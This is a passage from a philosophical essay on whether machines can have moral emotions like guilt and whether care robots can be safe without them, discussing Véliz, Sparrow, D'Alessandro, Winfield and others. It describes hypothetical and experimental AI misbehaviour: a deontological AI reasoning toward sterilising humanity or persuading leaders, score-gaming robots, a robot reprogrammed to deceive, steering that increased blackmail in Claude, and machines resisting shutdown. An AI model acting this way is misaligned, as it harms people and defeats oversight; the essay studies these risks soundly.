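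A fairly simple experiment would settle the question for guilt. "Guilty" and "remorseful" are among the 171 emotions, but the tests of behaviour focused on states such as desperation and calm. Researchers could have a model lose a user's file through its own carelessness in some runs and through a disk failure in others. If the "guilty" direction works like guilt, it should be more active when the model was careless, and strengthening it should make the model try harder to recover the file. Researchers could also suppress the direction. If that changed neither the model's apologies nor its efforts to recover the file, the apologies would be a matter of good manners, as Jang suggests.

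### A language model in the care robot

Suppose a language model now controls the home-care robot. When the patient asks it to keep her first fall secret, it has a good chance of noticing that she is frightened of losing her home, which the earlier designs needed a person to tell them. It can also come up with options that nobody listed. For example, it might offer to say nothing tonight if she sees a doctor tomorrow, much as the human carer did. It comes closer to him than any of the other machines in noticing her fear and finding the right words.

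A language model may also be too agreeable. Raters tend to like warm replies, so a model trained on their preferences could give a frightened woman the promise she wants. Its answer might even depend on whether she asks "Will you tell my daughter?" or "Will you keep this between us?"

After the second fall, the robot can write the daughter a better apology than any fixed rule would produce. But talking to people doesn't normally change a language model's training, so the robot's new caution lasts only as long as a record of the fall stays in the text it works from. A designer can keep that record in a file and have the robot consult it before each promise. If a technician clears the file, the robot will make the same promise again, whereas the carer remembers the fall whether he wants to or not.

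## Could a machine's moral emotion ever be equivalent to a human's?

A designer could give the care robot a memory that no technician can clear, but many philosophers would still deny that it felt guilty about the fall. Some claim only that rules, outcome scores and trained habits, as designers build them today, don't amount to guilt, while others claim that no machine could ever feel guilty.

The weaker claim, that existing machines have no equivalent of human moral emotion, is easy to accept. A person can satisfy the logicians' formula for guilt without caring, Arkin's team says its robot feels nothing, and nobody has shown that a language model's "guilty" state does what guilt does. These machines don't fully match even the function of moral emotion, and equivalence requires more. The stronger claim, that no machine could ever have an equivalent, needs an argument that also covers machines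 nobody has thought of yet. Philosophers have based such arguments on feeling, having a life of one's own, acting for the right reasons and being answerable to others.

### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one, but has no experiences. It cries at sad films without feeling sad. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent, and likens today's algorithms to it. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

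1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons, so other people's interests must matter to it.
2. Nothing matters to a being that cannot feel pleasure or pain.
3. Algorithms cannot feel pleasure or pain.
4. Therefore algorithms are not moral agents.

Most of the dispute is about the second premise. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it is responding to her reason, since it has never felt pain. One needn't have felt the same pain to sympathise (a man can sympathise with a woman in labour), but one must have felt some pain. For a machine that has felt none, she argues, values can only be items on a list, perhaps with a number for the weight of each. This description fits a list of duties and a utility function equally well.

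The third premise is about algorithms as they are now, which limits what the argument can prove. Véliz admits she can't prove this premise, any more than she can prove that rocks feel nothing. She also allows that machines may one day resemble us closely enough to call for caution, though they would probably need bodies like ours. If she is right, a machine can't be a moral agent without feeling, but a machine might still come to have feelings.

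In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) rejects the second premise. Believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything, and neither do many desires and intentions, so a machine without feelings might have beliefs, desires and intentions. It could know that people want their pain to stop, that pain changes how they act and that causing it is bad. It wouldn't know what pain feels like, but Semler thinks we rely on that knowledge less than we suppose. We understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we have no idea what its suffering is like. Someone who thinks she understands depression because she has been sad may well be mistaken.

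These examples show that we can understand the importance of suffering we have never had, but not that a being that had never suffered at all could do so. Semler concedes that there is no such being to examine, and asks why a small amount of pain should make so much difference. Perhaps it teaches us what it is for something to be bad *for someone*, which we may only need to learn once.

Semler's agent would feel no anger at injustice and no pleasure in doing right. If guilt and compassion require feeling, it would have neither. It would be a moral agent without moral emotions, so showing that a machine can be a moral agent does not show that it can feel guilt.

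Functionalists about emotion hold that a state is guilt because of what causes it and what it causes, and that the feeling is nothing separate from this. Any state with all the same causes and effects as human guilt would therefore be equivalent to it, whether neurons or computer chips produce it. Philosophical zombies are a problem for this view because they are hypothetical beings whose states have all the right causes and effects but who feel nothing.

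Yet David Chalmers, the philosopher who did most to make zombies famous, doubts that any exist. In 1995 he imagined surgeons replacing a person's neurons one by one with chips that do the same job. Applied to guilt, the patient's behaviour never changes, so he keeps saying that he feels terrible about what he did. If the guilt goes away, either it fades while he sincerely insists that it is as strong as ever, or a single chip switches it off. Chalmers found both implausible, and concluded that a machine organised exactly like a brain would have experiences like ours. His argument gives us some reason to doubt that machines could never feel guilty, but no reason to think that a robot feels guilty because its guilt variable has gone up by 36.

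### An app for Adam

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, describes Adam, whose father is in a coma. If the doctors do everything they can, his father will probably live another ten years in worse health. If they stop, he will probably die and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it suggests and sleeps well. Sparrow expects us to find this shallow, though we don't object to using an app to calculate a mortgage. Anyone could do the mortgage sum for the borrower, but the decision about Adam's father belongs to Adam, as does any remorse that follows.

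Sparrow draws on the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita to turn this into an argument about machines:

1. Only a being that could feel remorse about a decision can face a moral dilemma as its own.
2. We can attribute remorse to a being only if we can tell real remorse from false.
3. We tell them apart by people's faces, bodies and voices, and by the lives they lead among us.
4. Machines have no such faces, bodies or lives.
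5. Therefore we cannot attribute remorse to machines, and they offer at most a "shallow simulacrum" of ethics.

Sparrow thinks the argument holds whether engineers give a machine rules or train it on examples, which would cover language models too. A chatbot might give Adam the same advice, word for word, as a woman who once had to make this decision about her own father, but her words would carry more weight because of what she has been through. Participants in Lyu and colleagues' experiments changed their moral views after arguing with a chatbot, but a chatbot can be persuasive without having the authority that comes from such experience.

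The second premise is the weak point. Even if we could never tell whether a machine's remorse was real, it wouldn't follow that the machine had none. The Parkinson's patients whom Arkin and colleagues wanted to help may feel a great deal despite their stiff faces. Sparrow could reply that these patients still have human bodies and lives. They do, but this suggests that expression is evidence of remorse rather than remorse itself.

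Mark Coeckelbergh argued in 2010 that human morality already depends on how people appear to one another, because we have no direct access to other people's minds. He thought a robot that learned to show emotions convincingly could take part in moral life in much the same way. He called such robots "quasi-moral" and worried more about robots that only follow rules, which he compared to psychopaths.

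Sparrow answers that we normally see that a friend is grieving, rather than inferring it from his face, and have no reason to doubt it. With a machine, the doubt would remain whatever it said. He is probably right about the doubt, but it has a simpler explanation. A friend has the same kind of body as ours and cried long before he could talk, so his tears are good evidence of grief. A language model learned to apologise from people's apologies and would probably produce the same words whether or not it felt anything, so even a convincing apology from it is poor evidence of remorse.

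Sparrow is also less certain than his title suggests that machines could never be moral. He says that machines will lack remorse "for the foreseeable future" and that he struggles to imagine one that had it. If a machine did gain an expressive body and a place in our daily lives, he suspects it would be unclear whether it was still a machine. The claim that machines cannot be moral would then be true mostly because of how he uses the word "machine".

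### The racist soldier

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) raise two objections to autonomous weapons. One, which resembles McDowell's view of kindness, is that good moral judgement doesn't reduce to rules, so engineers cannot program it. The other would apply even to a weapon that always chose the right target.

They imagine a racist who joins the army because he wants to kill people of the enemy's ethnic group. The war is just, and he obeys the laws of war and kills only legitimate targets. Most of us would still be appalled by what he is doing. We would also be uneasy about a sociopath who killed the right people but didn't care whether they were the right people. An autonomous weapon has no hatred, so it has more in common with the sociopath. The argument is:

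1. Anyone who decides whether a person lives or dies ought to decide for the right reasons, as well as reach the right decision.
2. To act for a reason, one must have certain attitudes, such as believing that something counts in favour of the act.
3. Machines have no such attitudes.
4. Therefore there is always something morally wrong with leaving such decisions to machines.

Purves and colleagues think other considerations could outweigh this objection but never remove it. Véliz gives a more peaceful example: a robot offers to carry a woman's heavy shopping. To the robot, she says, the woman's struggle is merely an instruction. Semler disagrees, arguing that if a machine believes helping strangers is right and wants to do what is right, it helps for a moral reason, even if it feels nothing.

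The disagreement depends on what a desire is. If a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action, a machine can have one. If a desire must include a feeling of wanting, this argument depends on the zombie argument. The sociopath example doesn't help us decide, because he has desires in both senses. He disturbs us because none of those desires concern the people he kills.

### Sympathy or duty?

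An older dispute about what makes people moral underlies these arguments. The Scottish philosopher David Hume held that reason alone never moves anyone to act. In his view, knowing that a stranger is in pain doesn't move us to help unless we also feel something. That feeling comes from sympathy. We see the signs of the stranger's pain and form an idea of it, and the idea becomes so vivid that we start to feel pain ourselves. Véliz calls her own view Humean.

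Hume's friend Adam Smith gave imagination a larger role. He thought we put ourselves in the other person's situation and consider what we would feel. To judge our own conduct, we ask how an impartial spectator would feel about it. This gives an attractive account of guilt, in which a person feels guilty because he sees his act as the spectator would and cannot sympathise with his own motives.

Tomczak (2023), in *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, considers whether a machine could play the spectator. A machine could know more about the world than any one person and might be less partial. But Tomczak thinks following moral rules is not enough, because a spectator who doesn't understand emotions cannot sympathise. Utilitarian scores also leave out whether someone's motives suited the situation, which is mainly what Smith judged. Tomczak therefore suggests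 using machines to supplement the spectator in our heads rather than replace it.

Kant's view seems more favorable to machines. He describes a kind man so overcome by his own sorrows that other people's troubles no longer move him. The man helps them anyway, because it is his duty, and Kant says that his conduct now has genuine moral worth for the first time. A machine without inclinations might seem to be in this position all the time.

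But Kant's moral agent also has to set his own ends. In *First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, Tasioulas (2019) points out that machines can achieve complex goals but cannot deliberate about what their ultimate goals ought to be, and he thinks no foreseeable machine comes close to doing so. Designers give a rule-based machine its duties and a utility-based machine its utility function, so the objection applies to both. Kant also thought that people need some feeling to be moral. He regarded respect for the moral law as a feeling, and wrote that someone with no moral feeling would be morally dead. The sorrowful man has lost his compassion but is still moved by duty.

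### Kennett's comparison

In 2002, the philosopher Jeanette Kennett used autism and psychopathy to test whether moral agency requires empathy. If Hume is right that it does, she reasoned, people with little empathy should make poor moral agents. Psychopaths fit this prediction, but according to Kennett autistic people don't, because although many have trouble working out what others feel, they care about doing the right thing and reason carefully about what it is. She concluded that Kant was closer to the truth, and that moral agents need a concern to act on good reasons, which psychopaths lack and autistic people have.

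"Empathy" can mean working out what someone feels (cognitive empathy) or being moved by it (affective empathy). Semler reports a proposal that autistic people have difficulty with cognitive but not affective empathy, while psychopaths have the reverse difficulty. Elisa Aaltola used that distinction to conclude, contrary to Kennett, that moral agency requires affective empathy. Geoffrey Bird and colleagues found in 2010 that people whose brains responded less to another person's pain tended to have trouble identifying their own feelings, whether or not they were autistic. Autistic people are therefore a poor example of moral agents without empathy.

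Psychopaths are not a clean test of Aaltola's view either, given the other problems Railton lists. Semler adds that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly.

Both conclusions are hard to apply to machines. A robot that can predict its patient's feelings but isn't moved by them has the psychopath's kind of empathy. But if its utility function gives her welfare a large weight, it will work hard to help her, which psychopaths typically don't do. Also, everyone in Kennett's comparison can feel pain and fear. Even if Kennett is right that people can be moral without sharing others' feelings, it doesn't follow that a being with no feelings of its own could be moral.

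### Holding a robot to account

Somebody who feels guilty, as opposed to merely sorry, accepts that other people may blame him and expect him to make amends. This suggests a further argument:

1. Guilt is appropriate only for someone whom others can rightly hold to account.
2. Others can rightly hold a being to account only if it can recognise their claims and would mind being blamed or punished.
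3. A machine that values nothing minds nothing.
4. Therefore guilt is never appropriate for such a machine.

Véliz supports the third premise by imagining a robot in a prison cell. Imprisoning it would make a good spectacle, but losing one's freedom is a punishment only for those who value it. When an algorithm wrongs us, we expect compensation from the people who designed it or were supposed to supervise it. She fears that if we start to blame machines, these people will escape blame.

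In 2004, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed a much less demanding account of moral agency, which they called "mind-less morality". An agent interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without being prompted, and can learn new ways of responding. It is a moral agent if it can cause good or evil. Such an agent is *accountable* for a harm if it was the source, but *responsible* only if it had the right kind of intentions. On this account, a hospital could trace an overdose to its dispensing software and withdraw the software without considering intentions.

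Floridi and Sanders's notion of accountability is a sensible one for running a hospital. Véliz objects that identifying something as a moral agent already treats it as a proper target of praise or blame. Whoever is right about the word "agent", accountability in Floridi and Sanders's sense requires too little to amount to guilt. The lorry driver's brakes can also be the source of a harm, and guilt involves much more than recognising oneself as the source.

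Perhaps designers could make a machine that takes blame seriously. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots will sometimes make mistakes about whom to attack, so they should be able to interpret human blame and respond to it properly. Semler imagines a zombie that has hurt someone, knows that this was wrong, can explain why and offers the victim compensation. Semler sees no good reason to deny that the zombie is responsible, but accepts that philosophers who tie responsibility to emotion will disagree. Philosophers also still dispute whether responsibility requires free will and whether only humans can bear it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes.

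Another limit of the argument is that people often feel inappropriate guilt. The only survivor of a plane crash may feel guilty for being alive, though nobody could hold him accountable for that. If a machine ever felt guilty, the argument would show that its guilt was misplaced, like the survivor's, but not that it was unreal.

### Does the public blame robots?

People may blame machines regardless of what philosophers conclude. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, asked 513 people in the United States about "Jarvis", who manages a company's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Each participant read that Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot able to make its own decisions. The scenarios also varied in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and in what happened next. Either a dry season left many local people seriously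 ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody was harmed.

Participants thought Jarvis had acted wrongly if Jarvis knew about the pollution, and it made little difference whether Jarvis was a person, a company or a robot. They were about as willing to say that the robot "knew" as that the employee did. They did not prefer a more cautious description for the robot, such as that it "had information", although Stuart and Kneer had expected them to.

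Blame was different. When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. The robot that knew about the pollution even received less blame when people fell ill than when nobody did, but this difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047) and needs another test before anyone relies on it. Stuart and Kneer suspect that once there are victims, people look for a human who is really responsible.

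In this study, "guilty mind" has its legal meaning of knowing about a harm or wanting it, which is separate from feeling remorse. People have been slower to attribute feelings to robots. In a survey published in 2007 by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, participants thought a sociable robot had some capacity for planning and self-control but almost none for feeling, a category that included embarrassment and pride. Opinions may be changing, since Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming reported in 2024 that about two-thirds of 300 Americans thought ChatGPT might have some degree of experience. Designers can learn from these surveys how people will treat a robot that causes harm, but the surveys are not evidence that the robot feels anything.

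### A robot with something to lose

Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio suggested in 2019 how a machine might come to care about what it does. Living things must keep their temperature, blood sugar and much else within narrow limits to survive. This regulation is called homeostasis, and Damasio thinks feelings are how a mind registers whether it is going well or badly. He and Man therefore proposed building robots from soft, easily damaged materials, with sensors throughout, that would have to keep themselves in working order. A tear in the robot's skin would then be bad for the robot itself, and it might have something equivalent to a feeling about the damage.

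If this proposal could work, whether a machine can have moral emotions depends on its design, and "never" is too strong an answer. The proposal addresses Véliz's complaint that algorithms don't care about their own existence and her suspicion that feeling requires a body. It also goes further than Balkenius and colleagues' plan to base a robot's values on the needs of a simulated body, because damage to a simulated body need not threaten the robot.

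But homeostasis cannot be sufficient for feeling. A thermostat keeps a room within a few degrees of its setting and presumably never feels cold. Nobody knows what else a machine would need. Even if a soft robot did feel something, it would still be *Homo economicus* if it cared only about itself. Man and Damasio recognised this and proposed tying the robot's feelings to other people's, so that their suffering would feel bad to it. The robot could then be distressed by another's distress, but it would not yet have what Haidt calls compassion.

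DeBaets (2014), in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, also thinks a machine needs a body and empathy to be a moral agent, as well as the ability to learn and a built-in aim toward the good. Unlike Véliz, she doesn't require consciousness, and she complains that philosophers use it as a condition that machines fail by definition. Her complaint is unfair to anyone who takes Man and Damasio seriously, because they treat feeling as something engineers might one day produce. It applies better to Sparrow, who doubts that anything capable of remorse would still count as a machine.

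### Which design has more to answer?

A longer list of duties or a better utility function wouldn't make a machine feel anything, or give it a life in which a decision could trouble it long afterwards. The arguments about zombies and moral authority therefore count equally against rule-based and utility-based AI. The claim that a machine cannot be punished if it values nothing also counts equally against both, because it depends on the argument about zombies.

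By the argument about the right reasons, a utility-based robot does better in some cases and a rule-based robot in others. The right reason to carry the woman's shopping is that her arms hurt. A utility-based robot that gives weight to her comfort responds to roughly that fact, and would not help if the bags were light. A rule-based robot with a duty to carry heavy bags would help even if she was enjoying the exercise. The rule-based robot does better with promises, because the right reason to keep a promise is usually that one made it, and a rule against breaking promises refers to exactly that fact. A utility-based robot keeps its promise because breaking it would score lower.

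Doubts about whether anyone can write morality down are a bigger problem for rule-based AI than for utility-based AI. Véliz gives the example of an algorithm that must not make people cry, and so needs an exception for vaccinating children. A utility-based robot would vaccinate the child without an exception, provided that its designer had scored health as well as tears. DeBaets also argues that a machine that only follows rules cannot be a moral agent, because it would break down when the rules conflict.

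Utility-based designs have more trouble with accountability. To be answerable to the patient's daughter, the robot must recognise that she has a claim to an explanation. A designer can write that claim into a rule, but a utility function can only count her anger as a negative, and the robot may find an easier way to reduce it than telling her the truth. But if Man and Damasio are right that feeling begins with things going well or badly for the one who feels, a utility-based design can at least represent that in its score, though Véliz would say that the score is still only a number.

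## Can such a system be safe enough without being equivalent?

A hospital can decide whether to leave a robot alone with a patient without knowing whether the robot could feel guilty. It has to find out how likely the robot is to do something seriously wrong, and whether anybody would be there to stop it. A machine might be safe enough for some jobs without having any emotions, and having something close to human emotion would not guarantee that it was safe.

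### Safe for what?

D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, calls an AI safe if its behaviour doesn't "unduly" harm or endanger people. He includes "unduly" because almost every action carries some risk, and sometimes every available option does harm. He also separates safety from morality. A dishonest, abusive chatbot that only a few thick-skinned researchers can talk to behaves badly but endangers nobody. A machine that sacrifices human test subjects because the results will save more lives is unsafe, even though it may be following a respectable moral theory.

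D'Alessandro leaves others to decide how much harm is undue. For an ordinary machine, the answer depends on the task, which harms count, who is supervising and what the machine would replace. A machine is safe enough if its risk of serious wrongdoing is low enough for a stated task, setting and degree of oversight.

Whether the home-care robot is safe enough for night duty depends on its task, which harms count, who reviews its decisions, and what the alternative is. Its task might be only to call for help after a fall, or it might include handing out medicine and deciding what to tell the family. The harms might be injuries alone, or they might include lies and broken confidences. A nurse might review its decisions every morning, or nobody might. Suppose that 1,000 nights would bring 2 serious failures with a trained carer, 4 with the robot, 9 with an alarm button that the patient may not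 manage to press, and 15 if she were alone. The robot would then be a poor replacement for the carer but a good one for the button. The Andersons point out that there aren't enough carers, so for many patients the realistic alternative to a robot is being alone.

It takes a lot of evidence to establish that a failure is rare. If the chance of a serious failure each night is *p*, then

chance of *n* nights without a failure = (1 − *p*)^*n*

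If *p*, the chance of a failure on any one night, is 1 in 1,000, the chance of getting through 3,000 nights without a failure is about 5%. A tester who wants to be 95% confident that the robot fails less than once in 1,000 nights therefore needs about 3,000 nights without a failure, and the test nights must resemble real ones. Ten thousand robots with the same software may also all make the same mistake, because they share its flaws, whereas human carers have different weaknesses.

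### A Turing test for morality

In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed another way to test machines, the moral Turing test. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. The moral version restricts the conversation to morality. Allen, Varner and Zinser saw that this would favour machines that argue well, so they considered giving the judge descriptions of what the person and the machine had done instead. But then a machine could fail by behaving noticeably better than the person. As DeBaets explains, people often act in ways that we wouldn't accept from a machine.

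They therefore suggested a comparative version, in which the judge says which of the two is less moral. The machine passes if judges don't choose it more often than they choose the person. This no longer penalises a machine for being too good, but a dangerous machine could still pass. Suppose a robot does slightly better than a human carer in 99 cases and gives a fatal overdose in the hundredth. A judge who goes by overall impression might still choose the carer as the less moral of the two.

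Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, object to any test based on imitation, because a machine could pass by deceiving the judge or by reaching acceptable answers through bad reasoning. They prefer verification, in which designers make the machine's norms explicit and its decisions open to inspection. The moral Turing test still has defenders, including Bohn, who defends it in *The Moral Turing Test* and has since replied to criticism from the philosopher Diane Proudfoot.

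Arnold and Scheutz have the better case on safety. GPT-4 wrote more compassionate replies than trained crisis workers, so a language model might do very well in a written test of morality, but a good result would be little evidence of what it would do with access to a medicine cabinet. Verification is a more direct check, but it suits MedEthEx much better than a language model, because anyone can read MedEthEx's principle, while a language model's behavior depends on billions of numbers.

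### When the duties are the danger

Verification can establish that a machine follows its principles, but the principles themselves may be unsafe. D'Alessandro argues that this is true of several standard forms of deontology. This is surprising, because deontology seems a particularly safe theory to give a machine. Many deontologists hold that the reasons against harming someone are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting someone to the same degree. That is why it seems wrong to kill one person to save one other. But the same principle supports an argument against having children, which D'Alessandro adapts from the philosopher David Benatar:

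1. Having a child causes somebody to exist who will feel both pain and pleasure.
2. Causing pain is a way of harming, and causing pleasure is a way of benefiting.
3. A harmful act is wrong unless its benefits are dramatically greater than its harms.
4. The expected benefits of being born are not dramatically greater than the harms.
5. Therefore having children is wrong.

Suppose an average life contains 100 units of pleasure and 40 of pain. If harms count five times as much as benefits, the total is 100 − 5 × 40 = −100, so it is wrong to create that life, although it contains far more pleasure than pain.

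Most people who reached this conclusion would decide that one of the premises is false. D'Alessandro thinks we can't rely on a machine to do the same. Most deontologists hold that a duty applies to one's own acts and doesn't permit stopping other people's, so the machine might only refuse to help people have children, or switch itself off. But he expects people to replace such a machine, and he describes two ways a powerful one could become a threat.

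The machine might expect people to use it later to create vast numbers of new people, for instance by helping to settle other planets. Some philosophers think we should commit a smaller wrong now if that will stop us from committing greater wrongs ourselves later. A machine that agreed might conclude that it had a duty to disable or sterilise humanity first. Alternatively, it might try to persuade us to stop having children. It might need to convince only a few powerful leaders, and Lyu and colleagues' chatbots have already changed people's moral views by arguing with them.

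Other forms of deontology have different problems. Some philosophers deny that many deaths are worse than one, and a few of them would choose whom to save with a lottery weighted by numbers. In a choice between human extinction and the death of half of humanity, this lottery would leave a one-in-three chance of extinction.

D'Alessandro objects to fixing this with absolute safety rules that override everything else, because nearly every act has some chance of causing serious harm, and a ban on all such acts would forbid the machine to do anything. If the rule bans only acts whose risk is above, for example, 1%, it gives no guidance when every option is above 1%, even though the machine should still prefer a thousand deaths to extinction. A designer could instead count harms only twice as much as benefits. The life in the example then scores 100 − 2 × 40 = 20, so creating it is permissible.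 But the closer the two weights get, the more the theory resembles consequentialism.

The argument applies to an AI that is powerful enough to threaten humanity and acts strictly on one theory. No care robot is like that. People who think life is usually very good will also reject its fourth premise. But a weaker version of the problem affects ordinary machines, because a strong duty not to cause harm can favour doing nothing. A robot that gives much more weight to the harm it causes than to the harm it allows might leave an injured patient on the floor of a burning kitchen because moving her could hurt her.

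### A good stated wrongly

A utility-based machine wouldn't leave her there for that reason, but D'Alessandro doesn't think consequentialism is safer. Standard versions recommend a dangerous act whenever it has the best expected result, even if the designer has stated the good correctly.

If the designer tells the care robot to minimise falls, the most reliable method is to keep the patient in her chair all day. If the designer adds points for exercise, the robot may make her walk round the garden when she would rather read. Anything the designer forgets to include doesn't count towards the robot's score, so the robot will sacrifice any amount of it for a small gain in that score. On the scale that worries D'Alessandro, a machine told only to minimise suffering could succeed by making sure that nobody was left to suffer. The argument against having children led to the same outcome.

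Even a correct statement of the good might not make the machine safe. D'Alessandro cites a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which pleasure is the only thing of value and an AI could turn all human matter into a substance that feels as much pleasure as possible. Even then, Bostrom would want to set aside a small part of the universe for people.

Rule-based and utility-based machines tend to fail in different ways. A rule-based machine goes wrong mostly where its rules are missing, vague or too strict, often by doing too little. A utility-based machine always finds an action to take because it searches for the one with the highest score, but that score may come from an error in the formula. A more capable machine searches more widely, so an error that was harmless in a simple machine can become dangerous.

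When safety conflicts with a machine's morality and the possible harm is catastrophic, D'Alessandro would put safety first, because extinction is permanent and an excessive precaution can usually be reversed. We also can't be certain that we gave the machine the right principles or that it applies them correctly. If a machine concludes that humanity should end, it is at least as reasonable to suspect a fault in the machine as in our own judgement.

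### One line of code

A machine with good values stays safe only while the part of it that holds them is intact. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), Vanderelst and Winfield used a robot that, like their earlier one, predicted the results of its possible actions. A second robot again played the human, in a game where only one of two places brought a reward. The first robot had information about which place was correct and warned the "human" when it went the wrong way. After the researchers changed a single line of code that evaluated how desirable an action was, the robot went for the reward itself and ignored what the "human" wanted. Sharkey describes another version that deceived the "human" and sent it to the wrong place.

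The robot needed no new abilities to compete with someone or deceive them. To help a person, it had to predict what they would do, and the same prediction can be used to thwart them. In his contribution to Poulsen and colleagues, Winfield writes that every robot is vulnerable to hacking, but that the few lines of code holding an ethical robot's rules are a "single point of vulnerability". A user might also trick the robot into misbehaving without changing the code.

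Explicit norms are easier to inspect but may also be easier to find and change, which is a difficulty for Arnold and Scheutz's proposal. A language model has no single line that contains its values, but it isn't secure either. Sofroniew and colleagues greatly changed Claude's behaviour by making a small change to its internal state. A test result therefore applies only to the version tested, so a hospital also needs to know who can alter the machine afterwards.

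### With fear or without it

Arkin believes that machines could behave better than people in war partly because they lack some human emotions. "Fear and hysteria are always latent in combat," he writes in a passage that DeBaets quotes, and he thinks they push soldiers towards crimes. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can take risks to avoid shooting the wrong person. According to Sharkey, Arkin also argues that robots might have better sensors, combine information faster, be less prone to see what they expect to see, and report misconduct by the soldiers around them. He claims only that robots could do better than human soldiers, not that they would be perfect.

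Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, warned in 2023 of the opposite danger: a machine that can work out what people feel but has no feelings of its own at stake resembles a sociopath. They propose making machines vulnerable, so that harm matters to the machines, and building empathy on that. Sharkey reports a similar argument from Bonnie Docherty, who opposes autonomous weapons because people sometimes hold back from killing when they feel the weight of it, and a robot can't feel that. The philosopher Jesse Prinz doubts that empathy has much of this effect, because he thinks it motivates people weakly and is prone to bias. He agrees, though, that moral judgement requires emotions of some kind, such as anger.

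Arkin's robot is supposed to be safe because it has nothing to lose, whereas Christov-Moore's is supposed to be safe because it is vulnerable. The comparison with sociopaths is weaker than it looks, because a sociopath's danger comes from his selfish desires as well as his indifference to other people's pain. According to Sharkey, the psychologist Bertram Malle thinks robots need less empathy than we do because they have no selfish tendencies to restrain. But a task can have the same effect as a selfish desire. Vanderelst and Winfield's competitive robot ignored what the "human" wanted even though it wasn't greedy. Vulnerability also creates a risk, since a machine that cares about its own survival has a reason to resist anyone who tries to switch it off.

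The experiments on Claude give some support to both sides. Pushing the model towards "desperate" led to more blackmail, as Arkin might expect, but so did pushing it away from "nervous". Some emotion-like states make a system more dangerous, and others seem to restrain it. A designer may be able to get the restraint without the vulnerability. For example, Arkin's guilt variable takes weapons away from a robot even though the robot has nothing of its own at stake.

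### The risks of a kind voice

A machine can also cause harm by seeming to care. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan distinguish trusting something because it is reliable, as we trust a car to start, from trusting a friend because we understand why she acts as she does. They think people could trust a machine in both ways if it really acted on moral principles. But a robot with a warm voice may win a patient's trust before anyone has checked how it behaves. The patient may then tell the robot things she should tell a doctor, or believe it when it says a fall was nothing to worry about.

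Formosa and Ryan compare a robot's display of emotion to an actor's performance, which doesn't deceive anyone who knows it is an act. Rosas goes further, arguing that such mimicry isn't deception if the robot really follows caring principles. These defences work for most adults, but a patient with dementia may not remember that the robot is acting. Young children readily assume that a robot has feelings, and Formosa and Ryan report a concern that attachment to one could make it harder for children to bond with people. Another worry is that families and institutions will use a robot's company as an excuse to neglect isolated older people.

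In 2025, Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI reported a four-week experiment in which 981 people used ChatGPT. Those who chose to use it more each day also reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence on it. This doesn't establish that the chatbot made them lonely, since lonely people may use it more.

Researchers' words can mislead people too. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist whom Amanda Sharkey quotes, calls terms such as "ethical" and "humane" linguistic Trojan horses, because readers who accept them also take in ideas like kindness and mercy that have no counterpart in the machine. Calling a number in Arkin's program "guilt" is just as risky.

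Winfield suggests a better basis for trust. A patient should be able to ask her robot "What would you do if I fell down?" and get a plain answer. If the robot consistently does what it said it would, she has good reason to rely on it. An emotional display could help in the same way if it tracked something real, for example if the robot sounded hesitant only when its estimate of a risk was uncertain.

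### Safe machines or moral ones?

Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argued in 2019 that engineers should build safe machines rather than moral ones. A lift door can crush someone, but it needs a sensor rather than ethics. According to Formosa and Ryan, the pair also recommend restricting where a machine operates. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, makes moves that its designers can't predict, but this doesn't matter because it can only play Go. Robbins later added the example of a dishwasher, which can't hit anybody because it washes dishes inside a box. When a task does call for moral judgement, a machine can advise the person who decides. Corti, for instance, analyses emergency calls and gives the operator an estimate of how likely it is that the caller is having a heart attack.

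The Andersons reply that ethics involves more than preventing harm. A robot looking after a small child might rightly push him over, and hurt him a little, to stop him from running in front of a car.

Formosa and Ryan call the choice between safe and moral machines a false dichotomy. They agree that a toaster needs only to be safe, but they describe three kinds of case in which safety isn't enough and there may be no time to ask a person:

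- Doing nothing would allow harm. A safe robot won't push anyone into a river, but it won't pull anyone out either.
- One person's safety conflicts with another's, as when a robotic triage nurse has too little medicine for everyone who needs it.
- Safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient refuses her medicine.

Fabio Fossa, another contributor to Poulsen and colleagues' paper, gives a harder example of the last kind. A seriously ill patient of sound mind decides to stop eating. Her robot carries on feeding her, gently and without injuring her. The robot is working safely, but many people would find what it is doing appalling.

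Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could answer that the designer should have added a rule to stop when the patient says no. That would help, but "safety" would then include respect for her wishes, and the argument would partly be about what the word means. The remaining dispute is about who should make the moral decision: the designer in advance, a person on the spot, or the machine. Formosa and Ryan are right that a person on the spot is sometimes too slow. A self-driving car that is about to crash can't wait for advice, but a care robot usually has time to telephone a nurse.

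As a compromise, Adam Poulsen would let a machine make moral choices only within limits that keep people safe. His example is a wheelchair that lets an impatient patient steer, because she values her independence, but takes back control if she is about to hit something. This seems sensible for most care robots, although Fossa's example suggests that physical safety shouldn't always come first. D'Alessandro, too, gives safety priority only when the possible harm is catastrophic.

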